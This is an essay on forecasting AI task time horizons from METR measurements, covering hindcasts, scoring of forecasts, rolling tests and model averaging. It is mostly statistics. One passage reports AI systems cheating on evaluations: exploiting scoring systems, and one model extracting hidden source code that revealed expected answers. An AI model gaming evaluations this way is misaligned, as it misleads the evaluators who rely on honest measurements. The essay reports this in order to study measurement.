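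Kokotajlo's forecast depends on the combination of growth curve and doubling time. Switching from superexponential to exponential growth moved his date for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034, but exponential growth with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030. He was unsure whether to keep the horizon required for an automated coder the same in this comparison, because a different trend would also change his view of what a given horizon means. If horizons grow more slowly, he might decide that an automated coder needs a shorter one, which would offset part of the delay.

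## How earlier extrapolations fared

METR has now measured enough new AI systems to check early forecasts against results that the forecasters had not seen. The simplest check starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about 60 minutes in late February 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. At the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated for the period since 2019, its horizon should have been

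60 minutes × 2^(346 / 207) = 3.2 hours

METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which corresponds to one doubling every 97 days. Uncertainty in the fitted doubling time doesn't explain the gap between forecast and measurement, because its 95% interval of 166 to 240 days gives horizons of 2.7 to 4.2 hours, while the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours. Even with Barry's correction for errors in the human times, Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice the predicted one.

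### Two rates from March 2025

The original time-horizon paper also discussed a faster, more recent trend, with a doubling time of about four months. The table extrapolates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at both rates. The measurements for the first four systems come from METR's original task suite, and the measurement for the last system comes from version 1.1.

| AI system | Released | 207-day doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured |
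|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 20 min | 1 h 32 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 h 44 min | 2 h 33 min | 2 h 17 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 27 min | 4 h 36 min | 2 h 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 h 30 min | 4 h 44 min | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 h 11 min | 7 h 10 min | 11 h 59 min |

The four-month trend missed by an average of 0.38 doublings and the slower trend by 0.75. But for the systems after the first three, the slower trend was more accurate, missing by an average of 0.30 doublings, compared with 0.37 for the four-month trend. Of two systems from the same month, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was close to the slower trend's forecast, while Opus 4.5 matched the four-month trend's forecast almost exactly. METR noted at the time that its result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours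 50 minutes, was within the 95% intervals of both trends.

Both rates were public before any of these systems came out. The exact 207-day figure includes data from o3, but using seven months instead gives nearly the same predictions. The starting point was chosen later, and it affects the predictions. On version 1.1, o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes. Extending that at 207 days per doubling gives 5.4 hours for Opus 4.6, just inside the measured interval.

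### Forecasts recorded in advance

In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR forecast an upper limit on the time horizons of OpenAI's systems over the next six months. It resampled its data to get many combinations of current horizon and growth rate, extrapolated each one, and took the 97.5th percentile at each future date. It also moved the starting point to an earlier date, in case OpenAI already had an equally capable system in-house by then. The limit for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR believed most similar methods would give less than 20 hours.

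Opus 4.6 came within an hour and a half of that limit in February, and Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, exceeded it. Both are Anthropic models, and METR measured them on the newer suite, so neither result strictly counts against a forecast about OpenAI. The results still suggest that the limit was too low for a 97.5th percentile. METR had assumed that the trend would not break, and it noted that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

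After GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He thought the data were also consistent with a one-time jump at o3, followed by slower growth closer to the historical rate. The next six months did not support that reading, as horizons on version 1.1 doubled about every 100 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

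AI 2027 made the opposite error, predicting faster progress than occurred. *tdko's Shortform*, on LessWrong, reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, up from a previous best of 20. A commenter read the scenario's superexponential curve as implying four hours by the end of 2025. In November, METR measured an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, three doublings short of four hours. The AI Futures Project later graded the scenario's predictions and put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised the figure to 75%, at which a year of predicted progress takes 16 months.

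Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, reported median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the best 80% horizon at the end of the year. The best measured value had already reached 3.1 hours by May. In January, Cotra forecast a median 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of around 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. If GPT-6 Astra can finish a task that takes a person a working week, as Faisal reported, the horizon had reached her 80th percentile by September.

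Her range of 15 to 40 hours, or 1.4 doublings, was also narrow for such a noisy measurement. The 95% interval around Opus 4.5, the leading system when she made the forecast, corresponds to a 60% interval of about 1.5 doublings if the errors are lognormal. Measurement error alone could therefore account for the full width of her range, even without any uncertainty about growth over the next year.

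A system's time horizon is easier to estimate once the system is out. Between the release of Opus 4.6 and METR's measurement, one forecaster polled Twitter followers, whose average answer of 7.9 hours was 0.6 doublings too low. The forecaster also predicted the horizon from scores on other benchmarks, using eight systems released since o3, and got a much higher figure, mainly because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Suspecting that Anthropic had published its most flattering results, the forecaster settled on about 8.7 hours. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, and ARC-AGI-2 turned out to be easier than it had seemed. The refitted estimate put Opus 4.6 slightly below GPT-5.3-Codex, reversing their earlier order.

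The forecasts for a one-month (167-hour) horizon cannot be settled yet. Kwa and colleagues' 80% interval begins in mid-2028, which already looks too late. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, even a return to the 207-day doubling time would produce a one-month horizon by November 2027. The interval could still prove right if growth slows further or if current horizons are overestimated. Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated the 2024–2025 trend, which gave an earlier forecast, with half its probability in late 2026 and 2027. They had little confidence in this forecast because the trend rested on only seven frontier systems.

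Forecasters have often revised their predictions towards the latest data. After the slower results of 2025, Kokotajlo predicted an automated coder in 2029. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him in November 2026, responding to METR's report on Anthropic, as expecting an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid AI progress driven by AI research, "in 2027 after all". thezvi describes the roughly twofold research speed-up in that report as several months ahead of AI 2027, and says Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. So AI 2027 overestimated the growth of time horizons in 2025 and, by this account, underestimated the speed of research in 2026.

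### Deciding what the outcome was

The measured time horizons used to score forecasts can be revised later. When METR switched to version 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at about an hour. The revision increases the 207-day trend's error for GPT-5 from 0.4 doublings to 1.0.

Cheating makes forecasts harder to judge, because the measured horizon depends on how cheating is scored. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting exploits of the scoring system as successes would have raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public system that METR (2026) had evaluated with the same agent software, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Depending on the scoring rule, its horizon was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours. The first figure is below Cotra's range of 15 to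 40 hours and the other two are above it. A forecaster who had not specified the scoring rule in advance could therefore use the same system to claim that growth was slower or faster than expected.

ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide all horizons by 2.3. This would not affect a forecast of growth, but it would affect any comparison between the horizons and a fixed number of hours taken from outside the measured series.

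The larger disagreement is over which tasks to count. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI agents in their own research. At 80% success, he finds that extrapolated METR horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons forecast by AI 2027 are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

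OpenAI's figures show substantial growth in time horizons at lower success rates. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a logistic curve through the two points for each date gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in the autumn, or a doubling every five or six months. This estimate is rough, especially for March, when both task ranges were well above the estimated horizon. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder work, the figures understate progress.

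These data are better evidence about how long horizons are in real work than about the shape of the trend. Past results on METR's benchmark can predict future ones well and still overstate what agents do in an office. METR has also begun to test less tidy work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations as part of its November update, and its staff did not judge any of them useful. A forecast of "month-long tasks" may therefore come true years earlier for software with automatic tests than for research that depends on judgment.

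### How a rolling test works

A fairer test than the two-point hindcast repeats the whole forecast at many past dates. At each one, the forecaster does the following:

1. Keep only the AI systems that METR had measured by that date, with the horizons published at the time.
2. Fit each candidate curve to those horizons, including any search for a start date or break.
3. Predict the horizons of systems released over, say, the next six and twelve months, with an interval for each.
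4. Compare the predictions with the later measurements, move the date forward and start again.

Using the horizons published at the time matters because later revisions, such as METR's change of suite, contain information the forecaster didn't have. Testing a model on the revised series uses better evidence of the speed-up than anyone had in 2025. Epoch AI's test, which refitted several curves as new observations arrived, is the closest published example of a rolling test for time horizons.

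The natural measure of point error is the number of doublings between forecast and outcome:

error = log₂(measured horizon / predicted horizon)

An error of +1 means the measured horizon was twice the forecast. The average error shows whether a method's forecasts are consistently too low or too high, and the average size of the error, ignoring its sign, shows how far off they usually are. The forecaster should report six-month and twelve-month errors separately, because a curve can do well at one forecast length and badly at the other.

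Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals. For 80% intervals it should be about 80%. The interval has to allow for the scatter of individual systems as well as for doubt about the fitted line. For a straight line through n systems, the standard error of a prediction for release date x is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where s is the scatter around the line in doublings, xᵢ is each release date and x̄ is their average. The 1 under the square root represents the scatter of the new system. Without it, the formula gives the uncertainty of the line itself.

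With ten systems released 2.4 months apart and a scatter of 0.6 doublings, the 80% interval for a new system six months after the last one is about 1.1 doublings either way. The 80% interval for the fitted line alone would be 0.7 doublings either way and would contain the new measurement only about 60% of the time. The range of 2.7 to 4.2 hours for Opus 4.6 was of this narrower kind because it included only uncertainty in the doubling time.

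A forecaster can get high coverage just by giving very wide intervals. The interval score corrects for this by adding the interval's width to a penalty for outcomes outside it. The penalty is the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, multiplied by ten for an 80% interval and by five for a 60% interval. Lower scores are better. Measured in doublings, Cotra's range would score 1.4 if the outcome were 30 hours, 3.7 if it were 11 hours and 5.6 if it were 71 hours. Doubling the width of the range would worsen the first score and improve the last.

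### Two or three doublings are not ten

A rolling test on time horizons can mostly check forecasts over a year or less, and a year is two or three doublings at recent rates. In the earlier example with a four-month doubling time, the five superexponential curves are only 0.2 to 0.4 doublings above the exponential after a year, about the size of the four-month trend's average miss in the table. After 40 months, when the exponential has doubled ten times, the closest of the five is more than three doublings above it, and the shrinking-doublings curve has reached infinity.

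The curve that predicts best over a short period can do worse over a longer one, as happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Heroy (2020), in *Metropolitan-scale COVID-19 outbreaks*, fitted exponential and straight-line growth to case numbers in 95 American urban areas up to 25 March 2020. The exponential fitted better in 92 of them. When Heroy compared predictions for the next five days, the exponential was nearly always more accurate one day ahead, but the straight line was more often better five days ahead. Growth had begun to slow, possibly because people were keeping their distance. In New York City, the exponential predicted far too many cases.

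What drives AI progress can also change between the test and the forecast date. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI itself in its report on Anthropic, and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Kwa and colleagues had expected automated research to speed up the trend at some point. A curve's accuracy in 2023 or 2024 is very weak evidence of how well it describes a period in which AI does much of the research.

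Testing forecasts over ten doublings would take almost three years at the pace between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, and more than five and a half years at a doubling time of 207 days. The whole series, from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, contains only 14.4 doublings, so it allows only one such test without overlap. That test would have to begin in 2019 or 2020, when there were hardly any data points to fit.

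### How few independent tests there are

Short forecasts provide more tests, but these tests are far from independent. All five predictions in the table start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If its true horizon was 85 minutes instead of 60, every prediction should be half a doubling higher. The systems also attempt mostly the same tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between the tasks that different systems complete. When the pace of progress changes, forecasts made before the change tend to miss in the same direction.

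If every pair of forecast errors has correlation ρ, the average of n errors is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ten systems and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Adding another ten systems from the same period would raise it only to 1.9.

Coverage is hard to judge from a few tests, even independent ones. If a forecaster's 80% intervals actually contain the outcome only 60% of the time, there is still about a one-in-three chance that at least four of five independent outcomes will fall inside them. Correlation between tests makes both lucky and unlucky runs more common, so the failure of the 207-day trend on both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence than two independent failures would be. The two failures are still good evidence that growth was faster than the long-run rate in that period, but they can't show whether growth will keep accelerating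 or settle at a new constant pace.

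## Averaging over curves, and whether the result is honest

Past horizons don't single out one curve, so some forecasters combine several. Model averaging gives each curve a weight and adds up their forecasts in proportion:

P(arrival by date t) = w₁ × P₁(t) + w₂ × P₂(t) + …

P₁(t) is the chance of arrival by date t if the first curve is right, w₁ is that curve's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The result is a single distribution of dates, called a mixture.

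A forecast distribution is honest if its probabilities match outcomes, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen, and if its width includes uncertainty about the shape of the curve. Nobody can yet check the first condition for a date years away, but readers can check the second by looking at which curves went into the forecast.

Failing the second condition usually leads to failing the first. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes the common habit of searching the data for the best-fitting form and then calculating intervals as if that form were known to be correct, which tends to make them too narrow. He cites simulations by Adams, who tried 114 ways of building a regression on data where the predictors were unrelated to the outcome. The average p-value (the probability of getting a fit that good by chance) should have been 0.5,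 but with the most opportunistic method it was well below 0.001. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, also warn that ignoring uncertainty about the model makes decisions riskier than they seem.

### Four ways to set the weights

Bayesian model averaging starts with a prior probability for each curve and updates it with the data:

weight of a curve ∝ prior probability × marginal likelihood

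A curve's marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed data under that curve, averaged over the parameter values its prior allows. A curve with many parameters spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it gets a high weight only if its extra flexibility improves the fit enough to offset this.

This works well if one of the curves is true and the priors are sensible. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, point out that if none of them is true, enough data will put all the weight on the closest curve. The weights also depend heavily on how wide the priors are. In their example, a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1 has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10. Raising the standard deviation to 100 hardly changes the estimate but divides the statistical model's weight by about ten.

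The bend of a quadratic trend could be such a parameter. Suppose the exponential and the quadratic each start with a weight of 50%. If a forecaster then makes an already wide prior on the bend ten times wider, the quadratic's weight falls to 9%. With Moss's dates for a 125-year horizon, this moves the average forecast from about April 2031 to April 2032, although neither curve's forecast has changed.

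Stacking chooses the weights that make the mixture best at predicting observations left out of the fit. With p₁(yᵢ) as the probability that the first curve gives to observation i when fitted to all the others, the weights maximise

Σ log(w₁ × p₁(yᵢ) + w₂ × p₂(yᵢ) + …)

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking when the true model is probably not among the candidates. But a curve's stacking weight is not the probability that the curve is right, because a mediocre curve can receive weight by predicting well the few observations that the others predict badly.

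When curves fit almost equally well, the data barely determine the stacking weights. Korenblit's stacking gave 64% of the weight to a piecewise trend and the rest to a straight line. Suppose the probabilities the two curves give each of 3,000 task results typically differ by 5% in relative terms. Changing the piecewise trend's weight from 64% to 50% would then lower the total score by only 0.07 points, and dropping the straight line would lower it by about 0.5.

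Equal weights avoid estimating anything, so they can't overfit. They do depend on which curves the forecaster thought to include.

A forecaster can also choose weights by personal judgment, as Lifland did for the three growth types in the AI 2027 forecast. This lets the forecaster account for arguments that scores on past data don't reflect, such as whether year-long tasks need skills that month-long ones don't. But two people with the same data can choose very different weights, and it may take years to find out whose were better.

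### Moss's dates as one distribution

Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives mean dates for a 125-year horizon of July 2032 for the exponential, December 2029 for the quadratic and June 2030 for the power law. Weighting the three equally gives a mean at the end of December 2030. The saturating trend almost never reaches the threshold, so the table treats it as never doing so. The medians and percentiles are approximate because they assume that each curve's dates follow a skewed (shifted lognormal) distribution with the published mean and 95% interval.

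| Weights | Mean | Median | 80th percentile | Chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each on exponential, quadratic and power law | December 2030 | October 2030 | June 2032 | 0% |
| Half on exponential, a quarter each on quadratic and power law | May 2031 | September 2031 | September 2032 | 0% |
| 30% each on those three, 10% on saturating | none | February 2031 | November 2032 | 10% |
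| A quarter on each of the four | none | November 2031 | none | 25% |

If the date might never come, the distribution has no mean. A forecaster could still average the dates of the curves that do reach the threshold, which would again give December 2030, but that average would leave out the one-in-four chance of "never". The distribution still has a median, which is 13 months later than with three curves, but it has no 80th percentile because only 75% of the probability falls on any date.

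The spread of a mixture has two parts:

variance of the mixture = average variance within the curves + variance between their means

With equal weights on the three curves that reach 125 years, disagreement between the curves accounts for about 60% of the variance. Leaving out that disagreement would cut the standard deviation from about 17 months to 11. For Moss's one-month threshold, the equal-weight mean is March 2028, within six months of each of the three curves' means. The variance there is much smaller, and disagreement between the curves accounts for about half of it.

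### What a six-point gap is worth

Equal weights don't account for how well each curve fits, so a forecaster might base the weights on the fit scores instead. One simple method, which Yao and colleagues call pseudo-BMA, makes each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the curve's ELPD-LOO. The best and worst of Moss's curves are about six points apart, so the best would get about 400 times the weight of the worst (e⁶ ≈ 403).

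Moss lists the power law first and the exponential trend (the straight line) last, apparently in order of score. If so, the exponential would get less than 0.3% of the weight, even though Moss describes all four curves as fitting equally well. When he added the older AI systems, the largest gap in scores shrank to about three points, which is a weight ratio of about 20 to 1. The choice to include more old data would therefore raise the exponential's weight relative to the power law's about twentyfold.

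The odds are so extreme because the method treats the gap as exact. If dᵢ is the difference between two curves' log scores on observation i, and d̄ is the average difference, the usual standard error of the total gap over n observations is

SE = √(n / (n − 1) × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²)

The standard errors of the two curves' own scores can't replace this, because both curves do badly on the same surprising results, and most of that shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

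In a small example, *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* compares four regressions that predict the energy content of milk. The worst is 4.7 points behind the best, which pseudo-BMA would turn into odds of 110 to 1 in favor of the best. But the standard error of the gap is 2.5, so it is less than two standard errors from zero.

Yao and colleagues improve on pseudo-BMA by randomly reweighting the observations many times, calculating the curves' weights each time and averaging them. The table approximates this for two curves six points apart, assuming the error in the gap is normally distributed.

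| Standard error of the gap | Weight of the better curve | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 99.8% | 400 to 1 |
| 3 points | 96% | 22 to 1 |
| 5 points | 87% | 7 to 1 |
| 10 points | 72% | 2.6 to 1 |

Even the calculated standard error may be too small. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) found that the usual formula for it is unreliable when two statistical models make similar predictions, when both are misspecified, or when there are few observations. Moss's curves clearly meet the first condition, and the kink in the older data suggests that the smooth curves meet the second.

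Roughly 3,000 task results may not be enough to rule out the third, because they come from only a few AI systems. Results from the same system tend to favour the same curve, so the formula, which treats them as independent, can understate the error. It would be safer to add up the differences for each system first, then calculate the error from those totals. With 15 systems, a six-point gap is an average of 0.4 points per system. If the totals had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the standard error of the gap would be about five points.

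Sivula and colleagues note that two models that make similar predictions differ little in predictive performance. This is reassuring when the goal is to predict more data of the same kind, but it doesn't help forecast arrival dates, because these curves make similar predictions only over the period already measured.

### The case for averaging

Averaging limits the damage from choosing the wrong curve. An equal-weight average of K curves gives the actual outcome at least 1/K of the highest probability that any of the curves gave it. If the 125-year horizon arrives before June 2031, a forecaster who used only Moss's exponential will have given that less than a 2.5% chance, while the mixture of three curves gives it about 60% and the mixture of four about 45%.

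This protection improves the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. Fragoso and Louzada (2015), in a review of Bayesian model averaging, cite a result that averaging scores better than a single model. In the examples in *Bayesian Model Averaging*, averaging also improved predictions of data not used in the fit. Petropoulos and colleagues report that the best entries in the M4 forecasting competition combined several methods.

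They add that combining helps most when the methods are diverse, so their errors are not highly correlated. Curves fitted to the same horizons don't fit this description well. If METR's latest horizons are too high, every curve that follows them will reach the threshold too early, and averaging won't correct the error. A forecast from different evidence would add more than another curve. Kwa's model of research automation is one candidate because it doesn't use time horizons, although it forecasts a different milestone.

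A mixture also includes the disagreement between curves, which a single curve leaves out. The exponential's interval for reaching a 125-year time horizon is 28 months wide, which looks reasonably precise, but the mixture shows that most of the uncertainty is about which curve is right.

### Curves missing from the list, and curves counted twice

A mixture covers only the possibilities that its curves cover. In an example from Draper, Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum brought together 43 economists and energy experts in 1980 to forecast oil prices. They ran ten econometric models under 12 scenarios for supply, demand and economic growth, and described one scenario as a plausible median case. Under that scenario, weighting the ten models equally gives a price of about $39 for 1986, with a 90% interval of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13, which is more than three and a half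 standard deviations below the mean if the distribution is roughly normal.

The ten models gave different results, so their average included some model uncertainty. But they all used the same assumptions about the world, and the interval didn't account for uncertainty in those assumptions. One of the other 11 scenarios resembled what happened.

Moss's four trends all assume that difficulty is linear in the logarithm of task length. If that fails for tasks longer than METR's, all four dates could be wrong in the same direction.

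Changing the weights can't add a missing type of trend either. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018), a comment on the work of Yao and colleagues, repeats their caution that a weighted average can't reproduce outcomes that arise in some other way, such as by adding two random quantities. Suppose progress to a threshold has two consecutive stages, each lasting two to four years. Any average of the two stages' distributions stays between two and four years, but the whole process takes four to eight. Similarly, Moss's list has curves that speed up and one that levels off, but none that speeds up until 2028 and then slows.

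Near-duplicate curves cause the opposite problem. The quadratic and the power law are both superexponential in Moss's fits, so equal weights on his three curves put two thirds of the weight on superexponential growth. Adding three more superexponential curves with similar dates would move the mean from December 2030 to August 2030 without any new measurement. A forecaster can avoid this by dividing the weight first between families and then within each family, as in the second row of the table of mixtures. Stacking handles exact duplicates automatically, because the score depends only on their combined weight.

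Like Yao and colleagues, Draper suggests building one larger model that contains the candidate curves as special cases. Moss's power law already includes exponential growth as a special case. The forecaster then needs a prior for its exponent instead of a weight for each curve, which removes the double counting. But there is so little data on how superexponential growth will be that this prior can affect the forecast as much as the weights did.

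A forecaster also can't avoid the choice by allowing every possible model. Draper considers a sequence of ten yes-or-no observations. A completely general model has to assign a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences, and ten observations provide little information about that many numbers. He concludes that when we are unsure of the model's structure, we can't count on the data to overwhelm the prior.

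The prior matters most in the tails. In the four-curve mixture, the 25% chance of "never" comes from two choices, the weight on the saturating trend and the prior on its ceiling. If half of that trend's runs had ceilings above the threshold, the chance of "never" would fall to 12.5%, and the 80th percentile would be a date instead of "never".

### A rule for how long trends last

A forecaster with no theory of when growth will change might use the default rule in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which Alexander calls Lindy's Law. Under this rule, the forecaster expects a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so he expects it to last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends in less than two.

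The rule assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted T years so far, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

P(no break within t years) = T / (T + t)

With T = 7 and t = 2, this is 7/9, which leaves a 2/9 chance of an earlier end, matching Alexander's 22%. Under this formula, the median remaining life is seven years, but the mean is infinite because very long-lived trends are common enough to dominate it.

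As a prior for breaks, the rule depends mostly on the date from which the forecaster starts counting. Alexander describes it as predicting when a trend will next change shape, counting from its last change. The pace of METR's horizons changed in early 2024, and may have changed again for Anthropic's systems in October 2025. The table applies the rule to the running example of a 12-hour horizon that doubles every four months.

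| Trend counted from | No break before 167 hours | No break before 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 85% | 59% |
| January 2024 | 62% | 30% |
| October 2025 | 21% | 7% |

A forecaster who counts from 2019 should arguably also use the slower 196-day doubling time. The thresholds then take longer to reach, and the first row falls to 77% and 48%.

The rule also doesn't indicate whether progress will speed up or slow down at the break. Alexander uses it to argue against people who predict an imminent plateau, but the 2024 break was a speed-up. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to halve or to double at the next break, and that no further break follows. The median time to reach 125 working years is then 57 months, whether counting from 2024 or from 2019. The 80% interval is 32 to 109 months counting from 2024 and 39 to 94 months counting from 2019. Both intervals are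 wide even though the example assumes the current doubling time is known exactly.

The record is too short to test the rule. In January 2025, a year after the kink, the rule would have given a 43% chance of another break within nine months. Whether or not the October 2025 break is real, one case can't show that 43% was wrong. The rule also assumes that the trend is observed at a random moment, which is doubtful, since people started extrapolating METR's trend partly because recent growth was striking.

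Alexander offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance. Forecasters know something about planned data centres and spending on AI, so they should adjust the prior. The rule is still a more defensible starting point than Moss's smooth curves, which assign no probability to a future break.

### Separate scenarios or a single distribution

Instead of using a mixture, forecasters can report each curve's forecast separately. Climate scientists similarly estimate the warming under each of several scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, which depend on political choices that are hard to predict.

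Separate scenarios show the reasons for each date. A reader who sees only December 2030 can't tell that it lies between two groups of forecasts and isn't the central estimate of any curve. Scenarios are also easier to revise. If evidence emerges that growth is slowing, a reader can give more weight to the scenario in which growth slows without redoing the whole forecast.

The weakness of scenarios without weights is that readers still need probabilities to make decisions, and will supply their own. The Energy Modeling Forum warned people not to treat its median case as a forecast. Draper nevertheless cites an estimate that governments and companies invested $500 billion in the early 1980s based on oil forecasts like these. Each reader can also pick the most familiar scenario and ignore the rest, which makes them as overconfident as they would be with a single curve.

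A forecaster can publish the separate chance from each curve beside the weighted total. Under the same approximation as before, the chance of reaching Moss's 125-year threshold by the end of 2030 is under 1% for the exponential, 87% for the quadratic, 75% for the power law and close to zero for the saturating trend. Weighting all four equally gives 40%, and leaving out the saturating trend raises that to 54%. Putting 70% on the exponential and 10% on each of the others gives 16%. Publishing both lets readers see how much the total depends on the weights and apply their own.
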